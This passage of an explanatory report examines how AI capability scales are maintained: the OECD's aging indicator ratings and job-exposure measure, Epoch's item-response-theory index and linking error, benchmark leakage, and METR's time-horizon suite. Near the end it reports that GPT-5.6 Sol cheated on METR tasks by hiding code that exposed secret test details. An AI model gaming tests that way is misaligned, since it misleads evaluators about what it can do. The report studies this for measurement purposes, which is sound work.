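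New tests will take the longest. The OECD planned a workshop in 2026 to choose levels that need them because they lack adequate benchmarks or competitions, with development to start in 2027. Even if everything runs on time, the first updates will rely on expert estimates for many of the upper levels, which a much better model would be the first to reach.

The OECD also plans to revise the scales to cover more capabilities, deal with overlaps between scales, account for systems made up of several AI agents, and make the comparison with humans more consistent. It will release the first full version only after it has received feedback and developed what its executive summary calls a "systematic updating protocol". The next edition may therefore update the ratings and revise the scales at the same time, so readers would need to know whether a rating changed because AI systems were reassessed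 or because the scale was revised.

### What had happened by June 2026

The table shows the age of the ratings at each point, counted from the middle of November 2024 and rounded to whole months.

| Date | Event | Age of the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Experts finalise the ratings | 0 months |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | 2 months |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI releases o3 | 5 months |
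| 3 June 2025 | The OECD publishes the beta edition | 7 months |
| November 2025 | The OECD publishes the technical report | 12 months |
| January to March 2026 | Planned time of the first update | 14 to 16 months |
| May 2026 | The OECD publishes its AI exposure measure | 18 months |
| June 2026 | The project page lists no new ratings | 19 months |

The processing delay *D* was about seven months. With an update in early 2026, the interval *P* would have been seven to nine months, and readers would have seen ratings about 11 months old on average. By June 2026 the ratings were 19 months old. At the recent pace, the frontier had moved about 24 points on Epoch's index in those 19 months, and the time horizon had grown by a factor of about 27.

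R1 and o3 were both available before the beta came out. If the update had appeared on schedule, R1 would have been rated 12 to 14 months after its release and o3 9 to 11 months after its own. In June 2026, both were still unrated, 17 months after R1's release and 14 months after o3's.

Work on the update may have continued despite the missing entry, and the OECD may have published a new edition since. The OECD wrote that it would carry out the update at the beginning of 2026, which could refer to the rating work or to publication. If it meant the rating work, and publication again took about seven months, the new edition would be due between August and October.

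The technical report sets out the methods behind all nine indicators and responds to the first feedback from computer scientists and policymakers. The OECD's abstract also mentions a draft tenth indicator, for consciousness, which the beta had left out, but it doesn't mention any new ratings. A summary on the European Union's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report*, lists creativity among the areas where AI lags, although the beta had put it at level 3, as high as language. This need not reflect a new rating, since the beta gave AlphaZero as its example of level 3 creativity and treated language models as typical level 2 systems.

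The AI exposure measure of May 2026 applies the indicators to jobs. In 2025 the OECD proposed a method for such an analysis. Job experts would judge what level of each capability a sample of occupations and tasks requires, and AI-based techniques and statistical inference would extend their judgements to the rest. The gap is the required level minus AI's rating. If a job needs level 3 in problem solving and AI is at level 2, the gap is one level.

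According to Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?*, the finished measure covers roughly 900 occupations. Office and administrative support has the smallest overall gap, at 0.8, and billing clerks and data entry keyers are at or near zero. The gap is 2.0 for production jobs, 2.5 for food preparation and serving, 2.6 for sales, 5.8 for legal occupations, and 6.4 for community and social services. A small gap means high potential exposure, but the OECD does not offer the measure as a forecast of job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and social choices, as Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* points out.

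In the abstract, the OECD compares occupations with "current AI systems" but doesn't date the ratings it uses. It probably used the November 2024 ratings, since the project page still listed no others a month after publication. If so, the ratings were 18 months old when the abstract was published.

An error of one level would change the results considerably. Wealth Professional reports that if AI's cognitive capabilities rose by one level, high exposure would spread from clerical work to computer and mathematical occupations, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences. The order of the occupations could change too, because only 0.6 points separate production from sales. If the index simply adds up the gaps in the nine domains, rating AI one level too low in one domain can inflate an occupation's gap by a full point. The measure is meant to help people think about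 the next five to ten years, and its starting point depends on whether AI has already gained a level since 2024.

### Do human abilities keep a scale stable?

The OECD argues that AI progress can quickly make a framework based only on benchmarks obsolete. Human abilities are relatively fixed, so a scale tied to them should remain stable and informative until AI surpasses the full range of human performance.

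FrontierMath Tier 4 was saturated after only about 14 months, but that did not change what level 5 of problem solving means. The OECD can replace an exhausted benchmark with a harder one without changing the level, if its experts judge correctly where the new benchmark belongs. They need to review that judgement regularly. In language, as the OECD notes, researchers sometimes make a shared task harder as AI improves, and the task may then belong to a different level.

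However, human ability fixes only the top of each scale, and the levels below it follow the history of AI. All nine ratings are at 2 or 3, which the OECD explains as an indirect result of how it built the scales, because the lower levels describe what AI had already achieved and the upper levels describe what remained. Experts drawing up the scales in 2015 would probably have divided them differently, and experts in 2030 might too. If AI reaches level 4 on most scales, the OECD may want finer distinctions near the top, even though people's abilities will not have changed.

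Some descriptions also refer to the engineering techniques of a particular period. Level 3 of the language scale mentions fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. Level 4 involves learning that allows major new versions of a system without significant changes to its architecture. A system that matched human language ability through another technique could fit these descriptions badly.

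AI may also not reach the levels in order. A single-number scale works best if AI masters easier levels before harder ones, but language models had a level 3 ability while still struggling above level 1. The OECD found a similar problem with hallucination, where language models make things up. The knowledge scale puts solving hallucination at level 5, but the metacognition scale expects critical evaluation of knowledge at level 3. The OECD says it may need to harmonise the two scales.

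Some scales compare AI with an average person and others with an expert. The OECD intends to clarify this human standard, and it may later add abilities that no human has. Either change would be a scale revision.

The metacognition scale is less likely to go out of date because it describes the demands of a task without reference to AI or humans. At level 3, for example, a robot reaches a door with an unfamiliar kind of handle and has to look for information or try different options. The task will be as demanding in 2030 as it was in 2024, whatever technique the robot uses.

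The OECD's argument is therefore strongest for level 5 and for levels that describe tasks in this way. But a rating can become outdated even when the scale stays the same. The clearest example is the level 1 rating of language models in problem solving. When the experts finalised it, the newest reasoning model they considered was the preview of OpenAI's o1, which they thought was still too brittle for a higher level. That was a defensible view of an early version of a new kind of model, but by the autumn of 2026 language models were solving research-level mathematics.

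Level 1 now looks too low, but that progress does not settle what the new rating should be. FrontierMath problems use standard mathematical concepts, so a high score on them mostly supports level 2. It is little evidence of the social and ethical reasoning in level 3 or the ability to find unstated problems in level 4. Hong found that even the two leading models fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee, which is a reason for caution about level 4. The OECD needs a new assessment to assign a level that meets its own rule. Until then, a reader who sees "level 1" without its date cannot tell whether language models still fail at harder problems or nobody has rated them since 2024.

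### Is slow expert review worth the wait?

Slow review has advantages for these scales. A level covers far more than one test can measure, and experts can reject a high score that doesn't reflect reliable ability. METR's trouble with cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol shows how large the error could be without such review. An error in the OECD's ratings would also affect hundreds of occupations through the exposure measure.

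Some delay in updating the ratings is tolerable because the levels are wide. Suppose AI gains a level on each scale every four years, and the published evidence is on average one year old. Each rating then has a one in four chance of being out of date, so about two of the nine would be. If AI gains a level every two years, the chance is one in two, and four or five would be out of date. With ratings 19 months old, as in June 2026, between three and four would be out of date even at the slower pace.

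Nobody knows which pace is more accurate, because the OECD has published only one set of ratings. A second set on the same scales would give the first evidence of how long AI stays at a given level, and so of how long updates can be delayed before the ratings are out of date. These times may well differ between language and, say, robotic manipulation.

The reasoning models that the beta missed are a reason not to rely on an average pace of progress. The experts had doubts about the o1 preview that a stronger model of that kind could overturn. Several ratings may become outdated at once when developers find a method that works across many domains, and an average hides this risk.

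A slow process also doesn't guarantee recent evidence. The OECD's discussion of metacognition names GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-4 was almost 27 months old when the beta appeared. Where no test exists, outsiders have little to check the experts' estimates against, however long the experts deliberate. The OECD expects that many researchers may disagree with its judgements.

Much of the delay in publishing the beta seems to have had little to do with careful rating. The OECD held its structured peer review in late 2024, finalised the ratings that November, and published them unchanged seven months later. It could keep the same experts and the same standard of reliability but publish the ratings as soon as the experts finish, and release the longer report afterwards.

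## How can new models and new benchmarks be placed on an existing scale?

Evaluators can place a new model on an existing scale by testing it on benchmarks already used for models on that scale. They can add a new benchmark by testing enough of those models on it. Statisticians call this linking, and school examiners have long used it to compare pupils who sat different exams. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses item response theory, a method taken from educational testing.

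### From scores to a scale

Every score in the index depends on the model's capability *C*, the benchmark's difficulty *d* and the benchmark's slope *a*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *d*)))

A model's expected score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases. The expected score is 50% when the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point.

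Two benchmarks in the index have the same difficulty, 145.4, but very different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should gain 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near 145, but useful over a narrower range. A model must gain about 13 index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 to do so on WeirdML.

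Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores, since none of them are known in advance. A model that outscores another on nearly all the same benchmarks gets a higher capability. A benchmark gets a higher difficulty than another if the same models do worse on it. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no benchmark in common, but models released between them connect the two through shared benchmarks. The fit doesn't use release dates or computing power, so the upward trend in the index comes from the scores alone.

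Benchmark scores determine only the relative positions of models and benchmarks on the scale. If Epoch added ten points to every capability and every difficulty, each predicted score would stay the same, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Epoch could also double all the distances and halve all the slopes without changing a prediction. It therefore has to choose where zero is and how large a point is.

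Ho and colleagues set their scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index instead fixes two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These models score 1.81 and 2.65 in the paper's units, so one unit equals about 24 index points. The paper estimates that the frontier advances by 0.55 units a year, or about 13 index points. This is close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI now gives for the period since September 2024.

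The formula has stayed the same since the paper, but Epoch has changed much of what surrounds it.

| | Ho and colleagues | Current index |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting method | Least squares: find the values with the smallest squared errors in the predicted scores | Bayesian: find a range of plausible values for each quantity |
| Fixed points | WinoGrande's difficulty and slope | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 |
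| Models included | Those with scores on at least four benchmarks | Those with at least four scores between 10% and 90% |
| Uncertainty | How far a value can move before the fit becomes 5% worse | 90% credible interval |

Under the new inclusion rule, a strong model that scores 95% on ten old benchmarks doesn't qualify until it also has results on four tests that are harder for it. Once it qualifies, all its scores count. The rule keeps out models that the index could place only very roughly, but it can also delay the rating of a model with many results if those results are on saturated benchmarks.

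Fixing the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 also affects the published uncertainty. These two models have no intervals, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. In the index's September 2026 edition, the interval is 2.8 points wide for o1, which lies between the two, 9.3 for GPT-4, which lies below them, and 6.4 for Claude Fable 5, which lies above them. The widths depend partly on how many tests each model has taken, but also on distance from the fixed models, and new frontier models will keep moving further above GPT-5.

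### Adding a benchmark, then a model

Suppose an institute adds a new benchmark to a scale of this kind. Two models already on the scale, at 150 and 155, score 30% and 50% on the benchmark. The benchmark's difficulty is 155, because the model at 155 scored half.

To find the slope, the institute converts the other score, *s*, into log-odds, ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)). A score of 30% gives −0.847. The model with that score is 5 points below the benchmark's difficulty, so the slope is 0.847 / 5, or 0.169.

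A new model scores 70% on the benchmark, which gives log-odds of +0.847. Dividing this by the slope puts the model at 160, 5 points above the benchmark's difficulty. The institute has rated the model without giving it any of the older tests.

Suppose the model at 150 had instead scored 35%. On a test of 100 problems, that is only five more correct answers, which could easily be due to luck. Its log-odds would be −0.619 and the slope would be 0.124, so the new model's 70% would put it at 161.8, which is 1.8 points higher only because the other model's score changed.

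Linking error is the uncertainty that comes from connecting a new test to an existing scale. Its size depends on how far the new model's ability is from that of the models used to make the connection.

| New model's score | Rating if the model at 150 scored 30% | Rating if it scored 35% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 155.0 | 155.0 | 0 |
| 60% | 157.4 | 158.3 | 0.9 |
| 70% | 160.0 | 161.8 | 1.8 |
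| 90% | 168.0 | 172.7 | 4.8 |

The new models are in the same order in both columns, but the distances between them differ, so a ranking can be reliable even when the measured rate of progress is not. To reduce the error, the institute needs a longer test or more models that are already on the scale, preferably spread over a wide range of capability. Testing the new model again would not remove the error, because a more precise estimate of its 70% score would still be converted using the same doubtful slope.

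### Refitting everything or holding part of the scale fixed

Epoch refits the whole index when it adds data, so old ratings may shift slightly, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes.

Comparing two editions shows how large the shifts can be. The earlier edition is the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which cover models released up to December 2025. The later edition is from September 2026.

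| Model | Earlier edition | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 142.3 | 142.7 | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.3 | +1.3 |
| Llama 3-70B | 119.1 | 122.6 | +3.4 |

Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in the earlier edition and slightly behind it in the later one. The two models' intervals overlap in both editions, so neither ranking was certain. New scores may not be the only cause of these changes, because Epoch has replaced its fitting method, possibly between the two editions.

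A refit lets later evidence correct an early mistake. Llama 3-70B's first interval, 94 to 125, was so wide that it gave almost no information, and the later one is 117 to 126. The later, higher value is probably the better estimate, but reports that quoted the old value no longer match the index.

The alternative is to fix the difficulty and slope of the benchmarks already on the scale and calculate only the capability of each new model, so that old ratings don't change. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a version of this method, which Epoch uses for its separate indices of mathematics and software engineering. Epoch takes each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, holds them fixed, and recalculates the models' capabilities from the scores in one field.

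Freezing a benchmark's difficulty also preserves any error in the estimate, and errors are most likely for new benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think their fit somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have yet done well on them. If an institute freezes a benchmark's difficulty at 160 when the true value is 155, every later model it rates on that benchmark alone will come out five points too high. An institute can reduce the problem by freezing only benchmarks with many results, or by freezing values only until the next scheduled refit.

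Either method fails if someone fixes the wrong reference point. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, Anthropic's in-house version of the index at first assigned 130 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the original June version. Anthropic later corrected the mistake. The October version scores about 134.3 on Epoch's scale. If GPT-5 stayed at 150, the mistake would stretch the gap between the two models from 15.7 points to 20, and a model that belonged at 160 would appear at 162.7.

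### How school testing reports linking error

The OECD's PISA study tests 15-year-olds in dozens of countries every few years. Each round contains some new questions and some from earlier rounds, which the OECD keeps confidential so that schools cannot teach them. The repeated questions link the rounds. A different selection of repeated questions would have produced a slightly different link, so the OECD publishes a link error for each subject when it compares two rounds.

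Anyone who compares a country's averages from two rounds has to include this error along with the sampling error of each average:

standard error of the change = √(first error² + second error² + link error²)

Suppose a country's average falls from 500 to 490, and each average has a standard error of 3. Without the link error, the standard error of the change is 4.2. The fall is 2.4 times that, which is statistically significant by the usual standard. With a link error of 3.5, the standard error rises to 5.5 and the fall is no longer significant. Testing more pupils would reduce the two sampling errors but not the link error. A comparison of two countries in the same round doesn't need the link error, because it affects both of them alike.

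The OECD has changed how it estimates the link error. In rounds up to 2012, it measured how much the difficulties of the repeated questions had shifted relative to one another. Since 2015, it has recalculated countries' earlier results using the new round's question estimates and measured how much the averages move.

A rough version of the newer method can be applied to Epoch's index, with models in place of countries. Among the ten highest-rated models in the earlier edition, excluding GPT-5 because its value is fixed, ratings had moved by 0.7 points on average by September 2026. That change is small compared with the models' credible intervals, but it is about a third of the two-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

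These ten models are all within four points of GPT-5, where a refit can't change ratings much. LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023 near the bottom of the scale, moved by 4.5 points. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are about 16 and 14 points above GPT-5, so a refit may move them more than it moved the ten. A credible interval from one edition doesn't show how far a refit would move a rating, because it describes the uncertainty given that edition's data and fitting method. To report something like PISA's link error, Epoch would have to recalculate the previous edition's ratings with each new fit and publish how far they moved.

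### What happens when an anchor leaks

An anchor is a model or benchmark that the makers of a scale hold fixed so that positions on the scale stay comparable when other models and benchmarks change. If problems from an anchor benchmark leak into training data, the leak can distort the positions even of models that never saw those problems.

A model with a true capability of 155 should score 50% on the invented benchmark, which has a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.169. Because this model saw some of the problems in training, it scores 70%, and the institute rates it at 160.

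The institute then uses this model to add a harder benchmark with the same slope and no leaks. The model scores 30%, so the institute puts the new benchmark's difficulty at 165, although it is really 160. When an entirely clean model with a capability of 160 scores 50% on the new benchmark, the institute rates it at 165.

If most of the recent models have seen leaked benchmark problems, their ratings rise by a similar amount. The ranking may not change, but the gap between old and new models grows, and progress looks faster than it was. A full refit limits this error if the models have also taken enough tests without leaked problems, since those scores pull their ratings back down. It can't remove the error if the leak affects most of the tests that connect the old models with the new.

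Zhu (2026) tested anchors for this problem in *The Price of Intelligence*, which measures how fast the price of AI services fell for a given level of capability. This required a scale that covered both old and new models, so Zhu fitted one to 4,605 scores from 782 models on 64 benchmarks.

Zhu set the rule for choosing anchors before estimating the scale. A benchmark qualified if it had at least ten scores from models on each side of 1 July 2024, so that it connected the two periods. Its scores among the later models also needed a standard deviation of at least ten percentage points, which excluded benchmarks that no longer separated recent models. Zhu first fitted the scale to the ten benchmarks that qualified, then held their difficulties and slopes fixed while estimating everything else. This prevented recent benchmarks with few results from distorting the scale, but it also meant that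 any defect in the anchors affected the other estimates.

If a benchmark has leaked, models that could have seen its problems should do better on it than equally capable models that could not. Zhu had planned to compare models released before and after each anchor's publication, but this was impossible for seven of the ten anchors, which were older than nearly all the models. A second planned test compared models by year of release. It was possible for nine anchors, six of which showed a difference.

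These results are consistent with leaks but don't prove them, because models from different years differ in more than their exposure to leaked material. For example, developers may have put more work into the skills that an old benchmark tests.

Zhu then rebuilt the scale without the six anchors. The ranking of the 496 models barely changed (rank correlation 0.998), but the price results changed far more. When Zhu treated the capability estimates as exact, the estimated annual fall in price for a given capability shrank from 59% with all ten anchors to 32% without the six. A second way of handling measurement error gave a similar reduction. Under the method Zhu had chosen in advance, the estimate shrank from 40% to 29%, a change too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

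Removing the anchors barely changed the order of the models, but it did change the distances between them. A ranking requires only the order, while any statement about the speed of progress depends on the distances. Gringras and Salahshoor also rely on the distances when they report that the typical academic paper tests a model 10.45 points below the frontier. Their finding that papers test weaker models is more reliable than the 10.45 figure.

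Agreement between two indices is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Zhu's scale has a rank correlation of 0.93 with Epoch's across 504 models, but Zhu points out that nearly any reasonable measure of capability would also correlate highly. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects more generally that the size of a step on Epoch's index comes from the assumptions of the statistical model, as it does with IQ. Epoch claims only that equal steps on the index should "in theory" be equally impressive.

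### Why shared tests are scarce

Linking depends on testing different models on the same benchmarks, but developers often choose different ones. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned when announcing new models in 2025, and found 231 across 139 releases. Of these, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release.

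A benchmark that appears in only one release doesn't link its results to other models unless somebody else runs it. A benchmark that only one developer uses, even repeatedly, links only that developer's models. Baack and colleagues looked at announcements but not technical documents or independent tests, so the true overlap in benchmarks is larger than their figures. But the first scores usually appear in announcements, and few others may be available in the first days after a release.

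The data behind Epoch's index are also sparse. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 they would have had if every model had been tested on every benchmark. Epoch fills some gaps by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards. This also reduces the bias that arises when developers publish only their best scores.

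In Zhu's data, developers themselves reported 40% of the scores on the ten anchors, the benchmarks that connect the two periods, but only 19% of the scores on the other benchmarks. For many old models, nobody will ever produce an independent score.

Only a few benchmarks are widely used. Baack and colleagues name GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, LiveCodeBench for programming, and the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Their popularity makes them useful for linking new results to an existing scale, but it also gives developers a reason to train for them and makes the questions more likely to leak. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models are behind the best closed ones.

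New benchmarks are less likely to have leaked, but often no model does well enough on them to show where they belong on the scale. GPT-6 Astra, at 166 on the index, scored 3% on FrontierMath Erdős. If that benchmark had ARC-AGI's slope, the score would put its difficulty at about 183, but with WeirdML's slope it would be about 209. A single score near zero mostly shows that the benchmark is hard, and is very little evidence of how capable a model would have to be to solve half the problems.

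Private benchmarks are also hard to link to a public scale. Anthropic has added many of its own benchmarks to its in-house version of the Epoch AI index. Too few results connect these with the public benchmarks, so scores on Anthropic's version are not directly comparable with scores on Epoch's.

Coverage is best for the most prominent models. Zhu found that measurement was most precise at the frontier, despite expecting it to be least precise there because benchmarks saturate. The typical standard error in the most capable fifth of models was less than half that in the least capable fifth, mainly because frontier models had been tested more. An index may therefore place a famous new model quite well but a minor one from two years ago badly. This is less of a problem for ranking the leading models than for measuring long-run progress, which requires placing weaker models well too.

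### Can one number describe a model?

Ho and colleagues use a single scale, which assumes that a model better at mathematics is also better at programming, vision and everything else by a corresponding amount. They accept that this assumption is false, but chose one number because hardly anyone had tried to link so many benchmarks before and they wanted to see whether the simplest version would work.

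The index mispredicts some models' benchmark scores. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Epoch acknowledges that a highly specialised model can score low on the index even if it is excellent in its own field.

Uneven ability across subjects also causes linking error. Suppose an institute adds a new mathematics benchmark using two models that are strong at programming but weaker at mathematics than their overall ratings suggest. Both models score poorly, so the fit overestimates the benchmark's difficulty. A model with ordinary mathematical ability that later takes the test will then be rated too high. Adding more linking models will not help if they all have the same weakness, so they should come from several developers.

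Epoch AI defends this approach by arguing that scores on different benchmarks mostly rise and fall together. Across 17 benchmarks, it found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 for those in different fields.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for further dimensions in the same data. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. The first combination accounts for about half the variation and gives every benchmark a positive weight, which fits the idea of a general capability. The second is much weaker and only borderline significant. Models that score high on it are good at carrying out long tasks with tools but worse at vision and mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that score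 highest on it are all versions of Claude.

These results support the index as a summary of how models have developed so far, but they don't show that a single ability lies behind the scores. The scores would also rise together if developers were working separately on mathematics, programming and vision because customers want all three. In that case, the pattern could weaken as soon as a developer concentrated on one field. The Epoch article treats the second combination as slight evidence for this explanation, because Anthropic has concentrated on programming and its models are not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

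Epoch's indices for separate fields partly solve this problem, and they showed Claude Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra in software engineering. But Epoch scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can't show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at programming. They also use benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general fit, so any linking error in that fit affects them too.

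A scale with several dimensions would describe models better, but it needs more data to estimate. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) rebuilds the index with separate axes for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. It finds that models have passed every human group on the scientific axis, while human experts are still ahead on fluid intelligence. However, four of its ten runs converged on a second solution that placed the human groups in slightly different positions. This shifted the dates when AI would overtake those groups by a few months to several years.

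## What should be done when models reach the top of a scale or its tasks prove faulty?

Maintainers who add harder tasks to a saturated scale should run several models on both the old and new versions before switching. If they repair faulty tasks, they should rescore old models as well as new ones. Most maintainers have done only part of this. METR's time horizon is the best-documented case. Between January and May 2026, METR extended its task suite, corrected a statistical mistake and then ran out of long tasks.

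### What the time horizon measures

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which METR expects the model to have a 50% chance of success. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It uses estimates where it has no reliable human times.

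For each model, METR (2026) fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and the slope *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the same S shape as the curves in Epoch's index, but METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, while Epoch estimates it from the models' scores.

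A hypothetical model with a 12-hour time horizon and a slope of 0.6 has an 82% chance of completing a one-hour task, 50% for a 12-hour task and 37% for a 30-hour task. Its 80% time horizon, a measure METR also reports, is only about 71 minutes.

A model with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length can have a much higher or lower chance on individual tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

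### A larger suite in January 2026

Time Horizon 1.1 revised the scale by changing both the tasks and the software that ran them. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. Most of the removals and changes addressed confusing instructions, scoring errors, or loopholes that let a model score points without doing the task. The number of tasks estimated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31.

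The additional long tasks made the ratings of strong models more precise. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But the new suite also changed the ratings of old models, even though the models themselves were the same.

| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
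| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Only the November 2023 version of GPT-4 moved outside its earlier confidence interval, but the oldest models moved down and the newer ones moved up. GPT-5's horizon was 26 times as long as the first GPT-4's on the old suite and 61 times as long on the new one. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, so progress looked faster although the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

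The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but this is less reassuring than it seems. METR had not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and reused their old values, so the earliest data points could not change.

METR handled the old results well. Its chart page lets readers switch between the old version, which covers models up to November 2025, and the new one. METR also publishes the data behind both, so readers can follow either series without mixing them.

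### A correction that needed no new tests

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. The method had penalized steep slopes, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. METR found that this had lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones.

The direction of the error depends on where a model's horizon lies among the tasks. Most tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so the curve is fitted mainly to tasks the model does well on. If that curve is too shallow, it crosses 50% at too long a task length and overstates the horizon. A weak model fails most tasks, so a curve that is too shallow crosses 50% at too short a length and understates the horizon.

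The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut equals a little over five weeks of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. Because METR could refit the curves to existing results, it could correct its estimates for withdrawn models as easily as for current ones, which kept the trend comparable.

METR recorded the correction in the chart's dated log, but its January announcement still lists the uncorrected values. Anyone who compares a number from that announcement with a later rating is therefore comparing figures produced by different methods.

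### Why values above 16 hours are unreliable

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, and none takes more than 30 hours. Even on a 30-hour task, the hypothetical model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed 37% of the time, so the suite has no tasks that it would nearly always fail.

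With so few long tasks, a single result can change the estimate a lot. If five 20-hour tasks were the only evidence and the slope were 0.6, a model that completed two would have an estimated horizon of 10 hours, and a model that completed three would have one of 39 hours. In the real suite, results on shorter tasks limit these changes, but they also make the estimate depend on the assumed shape of the curve.

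METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. When it recalculated as if the model had completed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to nine hours, even though this gave the model a better record. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the original curve shallow. Without them, the curve fell more steeply and reached 50% success at a shorter task length.

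Removing the roughly 15% of tasks that are public reduced the same model's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that a handful of them suited the model. Using other reasonable curves changed the estimate by a factor of about 1.5. Nearly all these alternative estimates fall within METR's published confidence interval, which often spans a factor of two in each direction. In a note on the measure's limitations, one of its main authors at METR (2026) complained that many people overstate the measure's precision.

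METR knew early that it would need longer tasks. Its February progress report described the new suite, released only in late January, as "now nearly saturated" (METR (2026)). In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours" and added the warning to its chart. A lower bound is the right way to report such a result because it shows that the model is above the measurable range without guessing how far above.

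Longer tasks take time to build because people have to complete them as well as models. Timing three people on each of ten 40-hour tasks would take 1,200 hours of skilled work, even if everyone succeeded. An organisation that starts building these tasks only when models reach the top of its scale will therefore have a gap in its ratings.

### How cheating gave one model three horizons

GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored its cheating attempts. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. In its intermediate submissions for some tasks, the model hid code that revealed details of the secret tests.

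The treatment of cheating matters so much because few tasks determine a horizon of this length. Suppose a model attempts five 20-hour tasks, completes one honestly, fails one and cheats on three. With the same curve as before, the results are:

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 1 of 5, or 20% | 2 hours |
| Exclude | 1 of 2, or 50% | 20 hours |
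| Count as success | 4 of 5, or 80% | about 200 hours |

Excluding the attempts discards most of the evidence. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it left no data on several informative long tasks, which made the resulting estimate of 71 hours highly uncertain.

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This rule has the best justification, because a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task. But the model might have completed some of those tasks honestly if the loophole had not existed, so the resulting estimate of 11.3 hours may be too low. Even under this rule, the confidence interval runs from 5 to 40 hours. How much a model cheats also depends on how the instructions are worded, which has little to do with its ability.

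METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. That was probably the best available judgement, but the trend isn't independent evidence here, because METR would need a working test to notice if a model departed from it.

Even with a better scoring rule, METR would have to close the loopholes and rerun the model on the repaired tasks. Older models might also need new runs if any had used the same loopholes without being caught.

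### What METR has published since September 2026

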